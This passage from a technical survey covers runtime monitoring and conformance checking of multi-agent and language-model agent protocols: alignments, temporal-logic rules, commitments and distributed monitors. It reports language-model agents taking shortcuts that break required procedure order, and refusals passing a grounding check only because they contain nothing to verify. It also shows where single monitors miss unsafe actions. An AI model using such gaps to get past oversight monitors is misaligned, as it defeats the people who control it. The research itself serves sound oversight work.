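The researchers then deleted, inserted or swapped an average of three activities per trace and tested whether monitors could detect the changes. The simplest monitor, which raised an alarm when fitness fell below a threshold, found 41% of the altered traces and had an F1 score of 53.8%. The best one also used the number of mismatches for each activity. It fed them to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags what it reproduces badly. This monitor found 95% of the altered traces and had an F1 score of 96.0%.

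That score is less impressive than it looks, because a monitor that flagged every trace would have an F1 score of about 93% on the same test set. The published rates imply that the set had about 150 altered traces and only 24 normal ones. The autoencoder raised false alarms on roughly 18% of the normal traces. A better summary is its AUC of 93.7%, the probability that it rates a random altered trace as more suspicious than a random normal one. The comparison with the fitness threshold also shows how much information a single score discards.

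The monitor's performance also depended on which model had written the log statements. The AUC of the monitor trained on Claude Sonnet 4.5's logs fell to 79.2% on Gemini 3.0 Pro's logs. On the logs of the two weaker models, it was below 50%, which is worse than chance.

In this study, the language model had finished its work before the monitored program ran. Its mistakes were in the code, where a developer could find and correct them. A language-model agent makes a new choice at every message, so correcting one trace doesn't prevent the next deviation. The results support using mismatch counts to find unusual runs, but they don't show how well this would work for an agent whose behaviour varies.

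### What an alignment can tell about a language-model agent

Aligning a recorded conversation with the process model is as exact for a language-model agent as for any other program, because the trace is fixed even if the agent behaves randomly. The alignment does not show how often the agent would deviate in new runs, and neither fitness nor precision measures whether the agent takes each permitted branch as often as it should.

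An alignment shows where a trace deviates from the model, but not why. In order-2 it inserts a quote, which is the Seller's message, but b2 broke the rule by accepting too early, since s1 was free to wait. The quote might also have been sent and then lost from the log. Someone has to look at the surrounding messages to decide.

Sometimes even the location of a deviation is ambiguous. In the trace ⟨request, accept, quote, goods, payment⟩, either the quote came too late or the accept came too early. Both repairs have a cost of 2, so if a program prints only one of them, its user won't see the ambiguity.

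Not every deviation is a fault. Van der Aalst notes that some hospitals use the phrase "breaking the glass" for departures from procedure that save lives. A Seller agent that ships urgent medicine before the Buyer has formally accepted might be a similar case. The alignment would still show the missing accept, and a person would have to judge whether the protocol or the agent needs to change.

A larger obstacle is that many agent tasks have no single correct flow. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests for tool-using agents, starts from the fact that an agent may take several valid routes through the same task. Alignments can still be used, since they compare a trace with every run the model allows, but someone has to write a model that allows all the valid routes. If the model omits some, the checker reports harmless choices as deviations. Loosening it until every plan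 fits turns it into a flower model.

*MANTRA* instead generates checks for each scenario. In one scenario, an employee asks for a monitor that the company already has in stock, so any trace in which the agent creates a purchase order breaks the policy. Neither these checks nor the rules that Elkoussy and Perez use require a model of the full workflow.

Alignments are a good choice for the messages of a purchase, where the protocol fixes most of the order and the Buyer and Seller both rely on it. The Buyer's own search for a supplier may take 5 steps or 50, which makes alignments a poor fit. A few rules about what the agent must and must never do are easier to write for that search and less likely to cause false alarms.

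## Checking temporal rules and commitments

A checker doesn't need a model of the whole conversation if it tests a trace against separate rules. Two rules from the purchase protocol illustrate how this works:

1. No accept comes before a quote: (¬accept) W quote
2. After every accept, a payment eventually comes: G(accept → F payment)

In order-2, b2 broke the first rule by accepting without a quote but kept the second by paying. The two rules also differ in when a monitor can decide them.

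### Temporal logic for traces that end

LTL was designed for programs that may run forever, so its formulas describe infinite traces. A purchase ends. LTL on finite traces, or LTL<sub>f</sub>, keeps the same operators but looks no further than the last event. In a trace whose last position is n:

- Fφ holds at position i if φ holds at some position from i to n.
- Gφ holds at position i if φ holds at every position from i to n.

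De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. GF payment means that payments never stop on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it means only that the last event is a payment, because there is no later position where a payment could occur. Order-1 would fail GF payment even though b1 paid, because it ends with the goods. FG payment means the same as GF payment on a finite trace. Rule 2 keeps its intended meaning because it requires a payment only after an accept.

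### When a monitor can decide

A monitor with only three verdicts (true, false and inconclusive) would call rule 2 inconclusive both before the accept, when the Buyer owes nothing, and after it, when a payment is due. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts that separate these situations:

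- Permanently satisfied: the trace keeps the rule, and no later event can change that.
- Temporarily satisfied: the trace would keep the rule if it ended now, but a later event could break it.
- Temporarily violated: the trace would break the rule if it ended now, but later events could repair it.
- Permanently violated: nothing can repair it.

A program computes the verdicts by turning the rule into a finite automaton, a machine that changes state with each event. Rule 2 needs two states, "nothing owed" and "payment owed". An accept moves the automaton to "payment owed", and a payment moves it back. Both verdicts are temporary because the automaton can always reach the other state. Rule 1 needs three states: "no quote yet", "quote came first" and "accept came first". The automaton can't leave either of the last two, so their verdicts are permanent.

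For order-2, the monitor reports:

| Event | Rule 1: no accept before a quote | Rule 2: payment after every accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10:01 request | Temporarily satisfied | Temporarily satisfied |
| 10:04 accept | Permanently violated | Temporarily violated |
| 10:07 goods | Permanently violated | Temporarily violated |
| 10:11 payment | Permanently violated | Temporarily satisfied |
| Case closes | Violated | Satisfied |

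The monitor can decide rule 1 at 10:04, but it can't decide rule 2 until the case closes, because b2 could always send another accept after paying. If b2 never paid, the violation would stay temporary until someone closed the case. A deadline would allow an earlier verdict, but LTL<sub>f</sub> describes only the order of events, so the designer would have to add a timeout event to the log or use a language with explicit times.

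Checking each rule separately can also delay a verdict. In the purchase deadlocked by two conflicting rules (no goods before payment and no payment before goods), separate monitors would report only temporary verdicts after the accept, but a monitor for all the rules together would immediately report a permanent violation.

De Giacomo and colleagues also allow rules that depend on the verdicts of other rules. A compensation rule, for example, starts to apply only when another rule is permanently violated. If a Seller receives an accept without having sent a quote, the purchase protocol could require it to send one before it ships. In order-2, s1 shipped at 10:07 without quoting, so the monitor would report faults by both the Seller and the Buyer. LTL<sub>f</sub> is too weak to describe these verdicts in general, but LDL<sub>f</sub>, an extension that De Giacomo and Vardi proposed, can describe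 them because it adds regular expressions. Its worst-case complexity is the same as that of LTL<sub>f</sub>.

### Passing because nothing happened

In order-4, b1 asked about toner, received a quote and rejected it. The trace contains no accept, so it satisfies rule 2 vacuously. This is the right result for a single case, since a Buyer that rejects an offer owes nothing.

Counting cases that never trigger a rule as satisfying it can distort statistics, however. Suppose that 90 of 100 Buyers reject their quotes, 10 accept, and 4 of those 10 never pay. Rule 2 holds in 96% of the cases, yet 40% of the Buyers that had to pay did not. A useful report therefore includes how many cases triggered the rule as well as how many satisfied it.

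A vacuous pass can also hide a mistake in the check. If the log uses the name "acceptance" but the rules use "accept", no event triggers rule 2 or can break rule 1, so every trace passes both. The paired traces used to test translated rules would reveal this mistake.

### Declare

Few designers want to write temporal formulas by hand. Declare, a language for modelling processes as sets of rules, offers named templates with a fixed meaning in LTL<sub>f</sub>. Rule 1 is the template "precedence" applied to quote and accept, and rule 2 is "response" applied to accept and payment. Other templates limit how often an activity occurs, require a choice between activities, or forbid one activity from occurring after another.

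A Petri net allows only the runs that someone has drawn. Declare allows everything that no rule forbids. The two rules above therefore accept a trace that consists of a single payment, with no request, quote or accept. To allow exactly the three complete traces of the purchase net, a designer could use these 16 rules:

- Each of the six activities occurs at most once (six rules).
- The trace begins with a request, and a quote follows it (two rules).
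- Accept and reject each need an earlier quote, one of them must follow the quote, and they can't both occur (four rules).
- Goods and payment each need an earlier accept, and each must follow an accept (four rules).

The net is easier to read for a conversation this rigid. Declare is more convenient when only a few of these restrictions matter.

### How SCIFF joined the two fields

Agent researchers had also been working on open rules of this kind. In the early 2000s, the EU-funded project SOCS developed a language for specifying and checking agent interaction protocols. The language and the program that reasons with it are both called SCIFF. Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2011) recount in *Modeling and verifying business processes and choreographies through the abductive proof procedure* that the project made no assumptions about the agents' internal workings and allowed whatever the rules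 didn't prohibit. The project's checking tool worked with the agent platform JADE, and the researchers tested SCIFF on auctions, contracts and medical guidelines, among other things.

The researchers later connected SCIFF to DecSerFlow and ConDec, two graphical languages closely related to Declare, with a program that translates the diagrams into SCIFF rules. Their plug-in for ProM, a widely used process-mining tool, sorts finished traces into compliant and non-compliant ones. It gave process analysts access to a method for checking agents' messages.

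SCIFF works with three kinds of statement. H(accept, 10:06) means that an accept happened at 10:06. E(payment, T) means that the rules expect a payment at some time T, while EN(payment, T) means that they expect no payment at any such time. With times in minutes, three rules for the purchase could be:

```
H(accept, T) → E(quote, T1) ∧ T1 < T
H(accept, T) → E(payment, T2) ∧ T2 > T ∧ T2 ≤ T + 60
H(reject, T) → EN(payment, T3) ∧ T3 > T
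```

In order-1, the accept at 10:06 creates two expectations. The quote at 10:03 fulfils the first and the payment at 10:09 fulfils the second. In order-2, the accept at 10:04 also creates an expectation of an earlier quote, which is violated because no event in the log matches it. An EN expectation, by contrast, is violated when an event does match it. The second rule includes a one-hour deadline, which LTL<sub>f</sub> could not express directly. Events can also carry data, so a rule can require the payment to equal the quoted price, as a trace expression with variables can.

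*Evaluating Compliance* (Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues, 2018) proves that a program can translate any LTL formula into SCIFF rules that accept the same traces. But checking the translated rules may never finish, because the translation adds rules that keep generating new moments in time. Many common business rules have simpler translations, so this matters less in practice. SCIFF rules can't in general be translated into LTL, because SCIFF can refer to data and exact times.

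### When an event may be missing

A quote may be missing from the log because the Seller never sent one or because the logging software lost it. SCIFF can allow for both possibilities through abduction, which means looking for assumptions that would explain an observation. Its expectations are assumptions of this kind, which it compares with the log. In *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues let SCIFF also assume events that may be missing from the log.

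The designer first marks each activity as always, never or possibly logged. The checker then searches for unlogged events that would make the trace fit a complete process model. If the trace fits without assuming any such events, it is strongly compliant. If it fits only with assumed events, it is conditionally compliant, and the checker lists them. If no assumed events would make it fit, the trace is non-compliant.

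Suppose that everything except the quote is always logged:

| Trace | If quotes are always logged | If quotes are possibly logged |
|---|---|---|
| request, quote, accept, goods, payment | Strongly compliant | Strongly compliant |
| request, accept, goods, payment | Non-compliant | Conditionally compliant: assumes a quote between the request and the accept |
| request, quote, accept, reject | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |

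In the second trace, order-2, whether b2 broke the protocol depends on how reliable the log is. The checker identifies what an investigator should look for, a quote that s1 sent between 10:01 and 10:04. An alignment would also insert the missing quote, but it would count the insertion as a deviation whether s1 never sent the quote or the log failed to record it.

The method can also accept too many logs. If the designer provides no information about logging, the method treats every activity as possibly logged. Order-2 then passes conditionally, and so does an empty log, because the checker can assume that an entire purchase happened without being logged. It is safer to mark an activity as possibly logged only when there is a known reason the log could miss it, such as a quote that the Seller may have given by phone.

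The checker can also handle an event whose name or time is unknown, but missing information slows it down. In the researchers' tests, it took a few seconds when at most one event description was completely unknown and about 4.5 minutes when up to four were. The search needs a maximum trace length because a loop in the model could otherwise produce endless assumptions.

### Tracking who owes what

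Unlike an expectation of payment, a commitment records who has to pay whom, because it has a debtor and a creditor. A quote or an accept, for example, creates a commitment.

A message creates a commitment, sometimes with a condition. The commitment becomes active when the condition is met, or immediately if there is none. The debtor discharges it by doing what it promised and violates it by missing the deadline. The creditor can also release the debtor early, as when a reject message releases the Seller from its offer.

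To track these states, Chesani and colleagues describe using the event calculus on top of SCIFF. The event calculus is a logic for facts that change over time. The designer lists which events start and end each fact. A fact holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since. For example, an accept event starts the fact "b1 owes s1 20 euros", and a payment of 20 euros ends it.

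For order-1, the record would look like this:

| Time | Event | Seller's commitment to supply | Buyer's commitment to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:03 | quote | Created, conditional on an accept | |
| 10:06 | accept | Active | Created and active |
| 10:09 | payment | Active | Discharged |
| 10:12 | goods | Discharged | Discharged |

If b1 had an hour to pay and didn't, its commitment would be violated at 11:06. No message marks that moment, so the monitor needs a clock signal to detect the violation. The violation record would identify b1 as the debtor, which an alignment with a missing payment doesn't do by itself.

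Commitments can't replace rules about the order of events. In order-2, no quote set a price, so neither the Seller's commitment to supply nor the Buyer's commitment to pay ever arose. A program that tracked only commitments would find nothing wrong with order-2.

### AgentLTL's tests of language-model agents

Elkoussy and Perez published AgentLTL in July 2026 to measure how well language-model agents follow procedures. A trace in AgentLTL is a list of tool calls, each with the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the list. Rules can refer to any of these, and can also cover every value of some kind in the trace, as in "the agent eventually writes back every file it reads".

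Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to rules the agent kept:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

If rule 1 of the purchase had a weight of 4 and rule 2 a weight of 3, order-2 would score 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. AgentLTL gives the order of the whole sequence a weight of 4, the order of pairs of calls and the number of calls 3 each, taking the right branch 2, and copying arguments from the prompt 1.5. It gives the lowest weight, 1, to getting every argument exactly right, because one arithmetic error can make all later arguments wrong.

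The benchmark has 12 templates for procedures with loops, branches and steps repeated for every item in a list. The tools do simple arithmetic and have neutral names such as "tool_a", so an agent can't guess the procedure from them. A program carries out each task to produce a reference trace of 2 to 50 calls, then derives the rules from that trace. Each model ran every template six times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 360 runs per setting.

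The agent ran in three settings. In the first, it worked unaided and the program scored the finished trace. In the second, the program blocked any call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third, the agent couldn't override a block, and the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Correct answers, unaided | Compliance, unaided | Compliance with warnings | Compliance with forced stops |
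|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.989 | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.433 | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.508 | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.944 | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.325 | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |

A model can answer correctly more often than another and still have a lower compliance score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but had a compliance score of 0.735, while Qwen3-Next-80B got fewer than half of the answers right but had a score of 0.874.

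Warnings helped five of the seven models, especially DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other two already had the highest scores. Forced stops lowered compliance for three models because an agent can't complete the remaining steps after its run ends.

Most violations concerned order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 98% of the checks on arguments copied from the prompt but only 15% of the checks on the whole sequence. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts when a procedure is laborious, for example by making several calls at once instead of one after another. Some of these violations may be harmless, because the rules come from a single reference trace. An agent that processes independent items in a different order can lose points even though the result is the same. The equivalent in the purchase protocol would be requiring goods before payment because the first recorded purchase happened in that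 order.

Another test required every file path, identifier and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. Gemma-4-31B met this rule in 1.6% of runs with an ordinary prompt and in 13.1% with a stricter one. But most of the additional passes were refusals, which met the rule only because they contained nothing to check.

### Training on the score

Elkoussy and Perez also used the score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Half of the reward came from compliance, a quarter from a correct answer, and a quarter from similarity to the reference trace. The training set had 300 examples from simplified templates.

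On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and compliance from 0.562 to 0.775, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two procedures left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and compliance from 0.628 to 0.803. The model seems to have learned something about following procedures in general, although one template, with branches inside nested loops, stayed at 0% correct. The gains can't be attributed to the compliance score alone, because the reward also included the answer and the reference trace. The result also comes from only one small model.

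The tools are a larger limitation because, unlike a real payment service, they always work and return the same result for the same input. In a real system, blocking a call halfway through a transaction could also do harm, for example if the program stops the delivery after the Buyer has paid.

AgentLTL also has no rules for coordination between agents. It could check whether b1 called a quote tool before a payment tool, but not whether b1 and s1 together followed the purchase protocol.

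### Checking messages between negotiating agents

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) proposes the negotiation rules that A2A and MCP lack, as a set of message formats with rules attached. For example, each offer must have the next turn number, the shares of an item can't add up to more than the whole, and nobody may move the deadline. A program between the agents checks each message and returns illegal ones to the sender before the other side sees them. It lets through legal but suspicious messages, such as an offer that is worse for its sender than the previous one, with a note attached.

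In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum. Two Llama models negotiated 30 times in each of three conditions:

| Model | Condition | Agreement reached | Average share of the maximum value | Standard deviation |
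|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| | Fixed message formats | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| | Fixed formats and checking | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| | Fixed message formats | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| | Fixed formats and checking | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The averages and standard deviations cover only negotiations that ended in agreement. The 90% figure is too low, because two of the three apparent failures were agreements that the scoring program hadn't recognised.

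Fixed formats alone produced 100% agreement, so checking could not improve it. Albayaydh and Zhao instead emphasise that checking made the results more consistent for both models. The evidence is good for the smaller model, but with 30 runs, the larger model's change from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be chance. They also don't report how often the program rejected a message, which makes it hard to attribute either change to the checks.

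A second test was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true value. With both models, the right bidder won all 30 auctions. But the winner bid its true value every time with Llama 4 Scout and only once with Llama 3.1. No rule about messages could have detected this difference, since an untruthful bid looks just like a truthful one. The researchers could measure it because they had assigned the values.

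In a third test, three agents had to divide five tasks, and they reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. The test's three conditions used the same prompts by mistake, so they could not have been compared even with more agreements. Both models are small by current standards, and each negotiated only with copies of itself, whereas agents from different firms will often use different models.

### Using more than one kind of monitor

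Temporal rules work well for requiring approval before an action but are clumsy for searching text for passwords. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, October 2026) presents AgenticRV, which runs different kinds of monitor side by side. It collects events from MCP, A2A and LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Each monitor receives only the information it needs, and a separate policy combines their verdicts to determine whether an action may go ahead.

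In the main experiment, a script played an agent that repairs computer systems and reports on the incident. A temporal monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup before each repair, and blocked any report marked as secret. A second monitor, written as an ordinary program, checked each report's destination and text. The script made 28 safe requests and 6 unsafe ones in each configuration:

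| Active monitors | Unsafe requests carried out | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Temporal monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Content monitor | 2 of 6 | 0 of 28 |
| Both | 0 of 6 | 0 of 28 |

The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report wrongly marked as harmless. The content monitor missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. Ferrando chose the requests to expose these gaps, so the figures show that the monitors can complement each other but don't measure how often real agents would need both.

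A further test removed information from the events. Without the incident numbers, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. In a purchase, the same mistake would let a quote for paper justify an accept for toner. Without the approval events, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports. Ferrando proves that, in general, an exact monitor is possible only if any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same verdict.

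A monitor that blocks messages also needs a rule for whether blocked messages count. Suppose a monitor had stopped b2's accept at 10:04, after which s1 sent a quote and b2 accepted again. The second accept is legal if the monitor counts only delivered messages, but if it counts attempted messages, rule 1 is permanently violated and the second accept is blocked too. Ferrando recommends keeping the failed attempt in the record for later review but basing permission on what took effect.

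One simple monitor increased the time for a call to a small LangGraph workflow from 0.2 to 1.3 milliseconds, a negligible delay for an agent that waits seconds for a language model. The timings don't cover monitors on other machines or rules that take long to evaluate. A language model chose the actions in only four runs, enough to show that the connection works but too few to estimate how often an agent would break a rule.

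Some requirements limit a rate over a moving window, such as "at most 1% of the last 1,000 accepts went unpaid." *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, notes that ordinary temporal logic about past events can't express such limits. Checking them takes another kind of monitor, with a language that can count events across many purchases. The result still describes only the purchases in the log.

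## Dividing the check among agents and organisations

Anyone with the complete log of a conversation can test any rule about its messages, but often nobody has the complete log. The Buyer's firm and the Seller's firm keep separate records, and neither wants to show the other how it decides on prices. Even within one firm, a single monitor may be too slow. In *Distributed Runtime Verification of JADE Multiagent Systems*, Briola, Mascardi and Ancona ran a protocol with 20,000 messages on the agent platform JADE. Each message took 0.14 milliseconds without a monitor and 1.93 milliseconds with theirs, almost 14 times as long.

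Alternatively, each agent or organisation can check its own part. This works for some protocols, but with others every part can look correct even when the whole is not.

### Projecting a trace

The projection of a trace onto an agent is the sequence of events in which that agent took part, in their original order. A program can project a protocol the same way, by keeping only the steps that involve the agent.

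Suppose the log of order-1 also contained two private steps: s1 checks its stock before quoting, and b1 checks its budget before accepting.

| | Events |
|---|---|
| Whole trace | request, check stock, quote, check budget, accept, payment, goods |
| Buyer's projection | request, quote, check budget, accept, payment, goods |
| Seller's projection | request, check stock, quote, accept, payment, goods |

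If each message counts as one event that sender and receiver share, both projections contain all five messages. Either side can then check the purchase protocol alone and would notice the missing quote in order-2. Projections have gaps when a third party is involved. For example, if s1 asks a warehouse to pack the goods, b1's projection doesn't contain that message.

### When the parts add up to the whole

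Mecheraoui and colleagues proved a theorem about when a check can be split without losing anything. The theorem applies to nested Petri nets, in which a token can itself be a Petri net. The outer net, called the system net, describes the environment, and each inner net describes one agent. The system or an agent can act alone, or the system can act together with one or more agents.

Their example is an automated assistant that serves two customers, r1 and r2. Letters stand for the activities. In the table, d1 means that r1 does d, and a+f1 means that the system does a while r1 does f. The log has nine traces, five of them distinct:

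| Times seen | Whole trace | System's projection | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | d1, d2, h1, h2, a+f1, a+f2, b2, b1 | a1, a2, b2, b1 | d, h, f | d, h, f |
| 1 | d2, h2, d1, h1, a+f2, a+f1, b1, b2 | a2, a1, b1, b2 | d, h, f | d, h, f |
| 1 | d2, e2, d1, h1, c+g1, c+g2 | c1, c2 | d, h, g | d, e, g |
| 1 | d1, d2, h2, e1, c+g2, c+g1 | c2, c1 | d, e, g | d, h, g |
| 2 | d1, d2, e1, e2, a+f1, c+g2, b1 | a1, c2, b1 | d, e, f | d, e, g |

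Each customer's projection has only three events and omits the many ways in which the customers' steps can interleave. This should make each check much smaller when many agents work at once.

The theorem states that the log fits the nested net perfectly exactly when three conditions hold:

1. Every event is well formed, meaning that it matches a step the net can take in some state.
2. The system's projection fits the system net.
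3. Each agent's projection fits that agent's inner net.

One can prove that a fitting log meets these conditions by taking a run of the whole net that matches a trace and deleting every step in which a given agent takes no part. The deleted steps do not change the state of the agent's inner net, so the remaining steps still form a complete run of that net. The same argument works for the system net.

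The proof of the other direction starts with a separate run for each component and follows the original trace event by event. When the trace reaches a private event, the agent's own run is in the state where that event is possible. When it reaches a joint event, the system and all the agents involved are ready for it, so they can take the step together. At the end of the trace, every component has finished.

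The paper's two-sentence argument for this second direction seems to need a further condition about names. Suppose the system net has the joint steps "accept" and "reject", and the Buyer's net uses the name "reply" for its part in both. In one trace, the Buyer decides to decline and then takes part in an accept. The Buyer's projection, "decline, reply", fits the Buyer's net. The system's projection, "accept", fits the system net, and an accept paired with a reply is possible in another state. All three conditions hold, yet the whole net forbids this trace. Different names for the two replies would solve the problem. The nine-trace log already has them, since f always goes with a and g always goes with c.

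A more important assumption is that the log records each joint action as one shared event. The theorem splits a single log, whereas two firms start with two logs and must work out whether they describe the same conversation. Suppose the Buyer's log ends with "goods, payment" and the Seller's with "payment, goods". Each fits the purchase protocol, but no single sequence of shared events could produce both. The two messages may have crossed on the way. A lost or invented message would leave an event in only one log, and neither firm could detect this alone if its own log still fitted the protocol.

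The theorem also covers only perfect fit. In order-2, the Buyer's and Seller's alignments would each insert the missing quote, so adding the local costs would count one missing message twice.

Mecheraoui and colleagues left experiments to future work, and there still seems to be no published test of the split. Members of the group later replayed logs on one whole net whose tokens carry data. If a token isn't where the next event needs it, the program moves it there and counts the jump. Carrasquel and Mecheraoui introduced this method in *Object-centric replay-based conformance checking* (2021), and Carrasquel and Lomazova applied an extended version to a real trading system in *Searching for Deviations in Trading Systems* (2022). They converted 552,935 messages into 73 traces with 2,259 events. Each trace covered one day of one order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell a security.

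Most of the deviations were orders whose price changed during a trade, for example from 105 to 100. Experts would have to decide whether the system or the model was wrong. Splitting such a log by order would be risky because it could hide deviations that involve more than one order. The system must serve the cheapest sell order first, but in one example it trades an order priced at 21 while another priced at 19 is still waiting. Neither order's own history looks unusual. The real log also contained violations of this priority rule.

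### The carrier and the bank

Suppose the Seller hires a carrier and the Buyer pays through a bank. The protocol allows the carrier to dispatch the goods only after the bank has confirmed the payment. The bank sends its confirmation to the Seller, and the carrier sends its dispatch notice to the Buyer. In one purchase, this happens:

| Time | Sender | Receiver | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | carrier | b1 | dispatched |
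| 10:25 | bank | s1 | payment confirmed |

The carrier dispatched too early, but no local log shows it. The carrier and b1 recorded only the dispatch, and the bank and s1 recorded only the confirmation, so each log would contain the same events in the same order if the carrier had waited.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. In a nested net, agents coordinate through the system net, so the dispatch rule would have to be part of that net. Both messages would then be joint events with the system, and the system's projection would show them in the wrong order. In this purchase, no participant acts as the system and keeps such a log.

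The carrier also had no way to follow the rule except by luck, because no message told it what the bank had done. The protocol violates the requirement of Chopra and colleagues that an agent's own messages be enough to decide what it may send. The best repair is to add a message:

1. The bank confirms the payment to the Seller.
2. The Seller sends the carrier a release.
3. The carrier sends the Buyer the dispatch notice.

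The Seller's log now shows whether the release came after the confirmation, and the carrier's log shows whether the dispatch came after the release. Together, these two local checks cover the original rule.

### Which agents need the same monitor

If the designer can't change the protocol, one monitor has to watch both sides of such a rule. Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017), in *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, present an algorithm that finds out which agents need to share a monitor. It builds on two coherence conditions from earlier research on protocols:

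- **Connectedness for sequence:** if one message must follow another, at least one agent takes part in both.
- **Unique point of choice:** if the protocol allows either of two messages but not both, at least one agent takes part in both alternatives.

The carrier and the bank violate the first condition. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate the second with four researchers writing a paper. If the results are good, Alice invites Dave to meet; otherwise, Carol invites Bob. If both invitations go out, each of the four has sent or received only one of them, so nobody sees the violation.

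DecAMon takes a protocol written as a trace expression and works as follows:

1. It puts each agent in a group of its own.
2. At every choice, it compares the possible first events of the two branches. At every sequence, it compares the events that can end the first part with those that can begin the second.
3. If two such events have no agent in common, they form a critical point. DecAMon then puts one agent from the first event in the same group as one agent from the second.
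4. It merges groups that overlap. If a must be with b, and b with c, all three share a monitor.
5. It goes back and tries the other possible pairings, to list all the groupings that the procedure can produce.

For the confirmation and the dispatch, step 3 gives four possible pairs: bank and carrier, bank and Buyer, Seller and carrier, or Seller and Buyer. Only one pair needs to share a monitor, and the other two agents can have their own. A bank would probably refuse to share a monitor with a carrier, but the Buyer and Seller may already trade on the same platform, whose operator could run a shared monitor for them.

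Ferrando and colleagues prove that one of the group monitors detects a violation at a critical point exactly when a central monitor would. The number of groupings depends heavily on the protocol's structure. A protocol with 15 agents, in which three parallel conversations had to finish before three others began, had 5,632 groupings. Listing them all took about two minutes, but finding the first took 9 milliseconds. In another protocol, one agent took part in every exchange, so each agent could have its own monitor. A variant with the same ordering rules but three separate pairs of agents had 16 groupings, all of which required some agents to share a monitor.

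The result changes if the log records sending and receiving separately. A "send" event then involves only the sender and a "receive" event only the receiver, so every message becomes a critical point. The Buyer and Seller would need a common monitor even for the simple purchase protocol, because it is impossible to confirm from the Seller's log alone that the Buyer sent an accept. Ferrando and colleagues note that some of these constraints disappear if one can assume that every received message was sent. Digital signatures could support that assumption between firms.

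A common monitor also has to determine which event came first. No chain of messages connects the bank's confirmation with the carrier's dispatch, so counters and vector clocks, which track causal order, can't order them. The monitor has to use clock times or the order in which reports reach it, which is good enough for events five minutes apart but not a few milliseconds apart.

### Monitors on JADE

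The monitor that Briola and colleagues built for JADE can project a protocol onto a chosen set of agents. It extends the Sniffer, a JADE tool that captures messages, so the agents' code stays unchanged. Every 100 milliseconds, it sorts the newly captured messages by timestamp and checks them. The delay prevents false alarms when messages reach the Sniffer out of order.

One test used FYPA, an industrial system that assigns tracks and platforms to trains in Italian stations. The monitor detected the errors the researchers had inserted into the order and content of messages. For example, it checked that the reservations a train requested formed a connected path and that their times were consecutive.

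The Sniffer caused most of the slowdown. In the test with 20,000 messages, it alone raised the time per message to 1.62 milliseconds, and the monitor, which checks the protocol, added only another 0.31. Part of the bottleneck was therefore the Sniffer's graphical display, which a purpose-built monitor wouldn't need.

Briola and colleagues tested projection only on this one protocol, where it worked as expected, and didn't measure how much time it saved. DecAMon's published timings are for computing the groups, not for running the monitors. Ferrando and colleagues report from experiments that, after the division, checking time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and doesn't depend on the number of agents.

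### Three firms and one shared log

DecAMon assumes that agents in the same group will let one monitor see their messages. Firms may agree to this more readily if they can keep their internal steps private. Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025), in *Federated Conformance Checking*, propose a method for this:

1. Each firm aligns its complete private log with its own private process model.
2. It publishes only the events that send something to another firm or receive something from one. It also publishes the alignment cost of each case and a version of its model in which the internal steps have no names.
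3. A program joins the public models by connecting each sending step with its receiving step. If a step has no partner, the models don't fit together, and the firms have found a design fault before looking at any log.
4. The program merges the public logs and aligns them with the joint model.

They tested this on a simulated supply chain with a manufacturer, a supplier and a shipper. The logs covered 297 cases and 6,660 events. The researchers then altered some of the cases to create three kinds of miscommunication:

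| Inserted fault | Cases | Visible in a firm's own check | Visible in the shared log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier reports a dispatch, but the manufacturer never records it | 10 | Manufacturer: missing event | Message sent but not received |
| The supplier records that shipment has started, but the shipper has no matching event | 19 | Shipper: missing event | Message received but not sent |
| The manufacturer records the delivery before the shipper does | 5 | None | Events in the wrong order |

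The supplier found nothing wrong in its own log, although it was involved in two of the three faults. The manufacturer and shipper each found an event missing but couldn't tell whether the communication had failed. The shared log showed the other side of the exchange and was the only log in which the third fault appeared.

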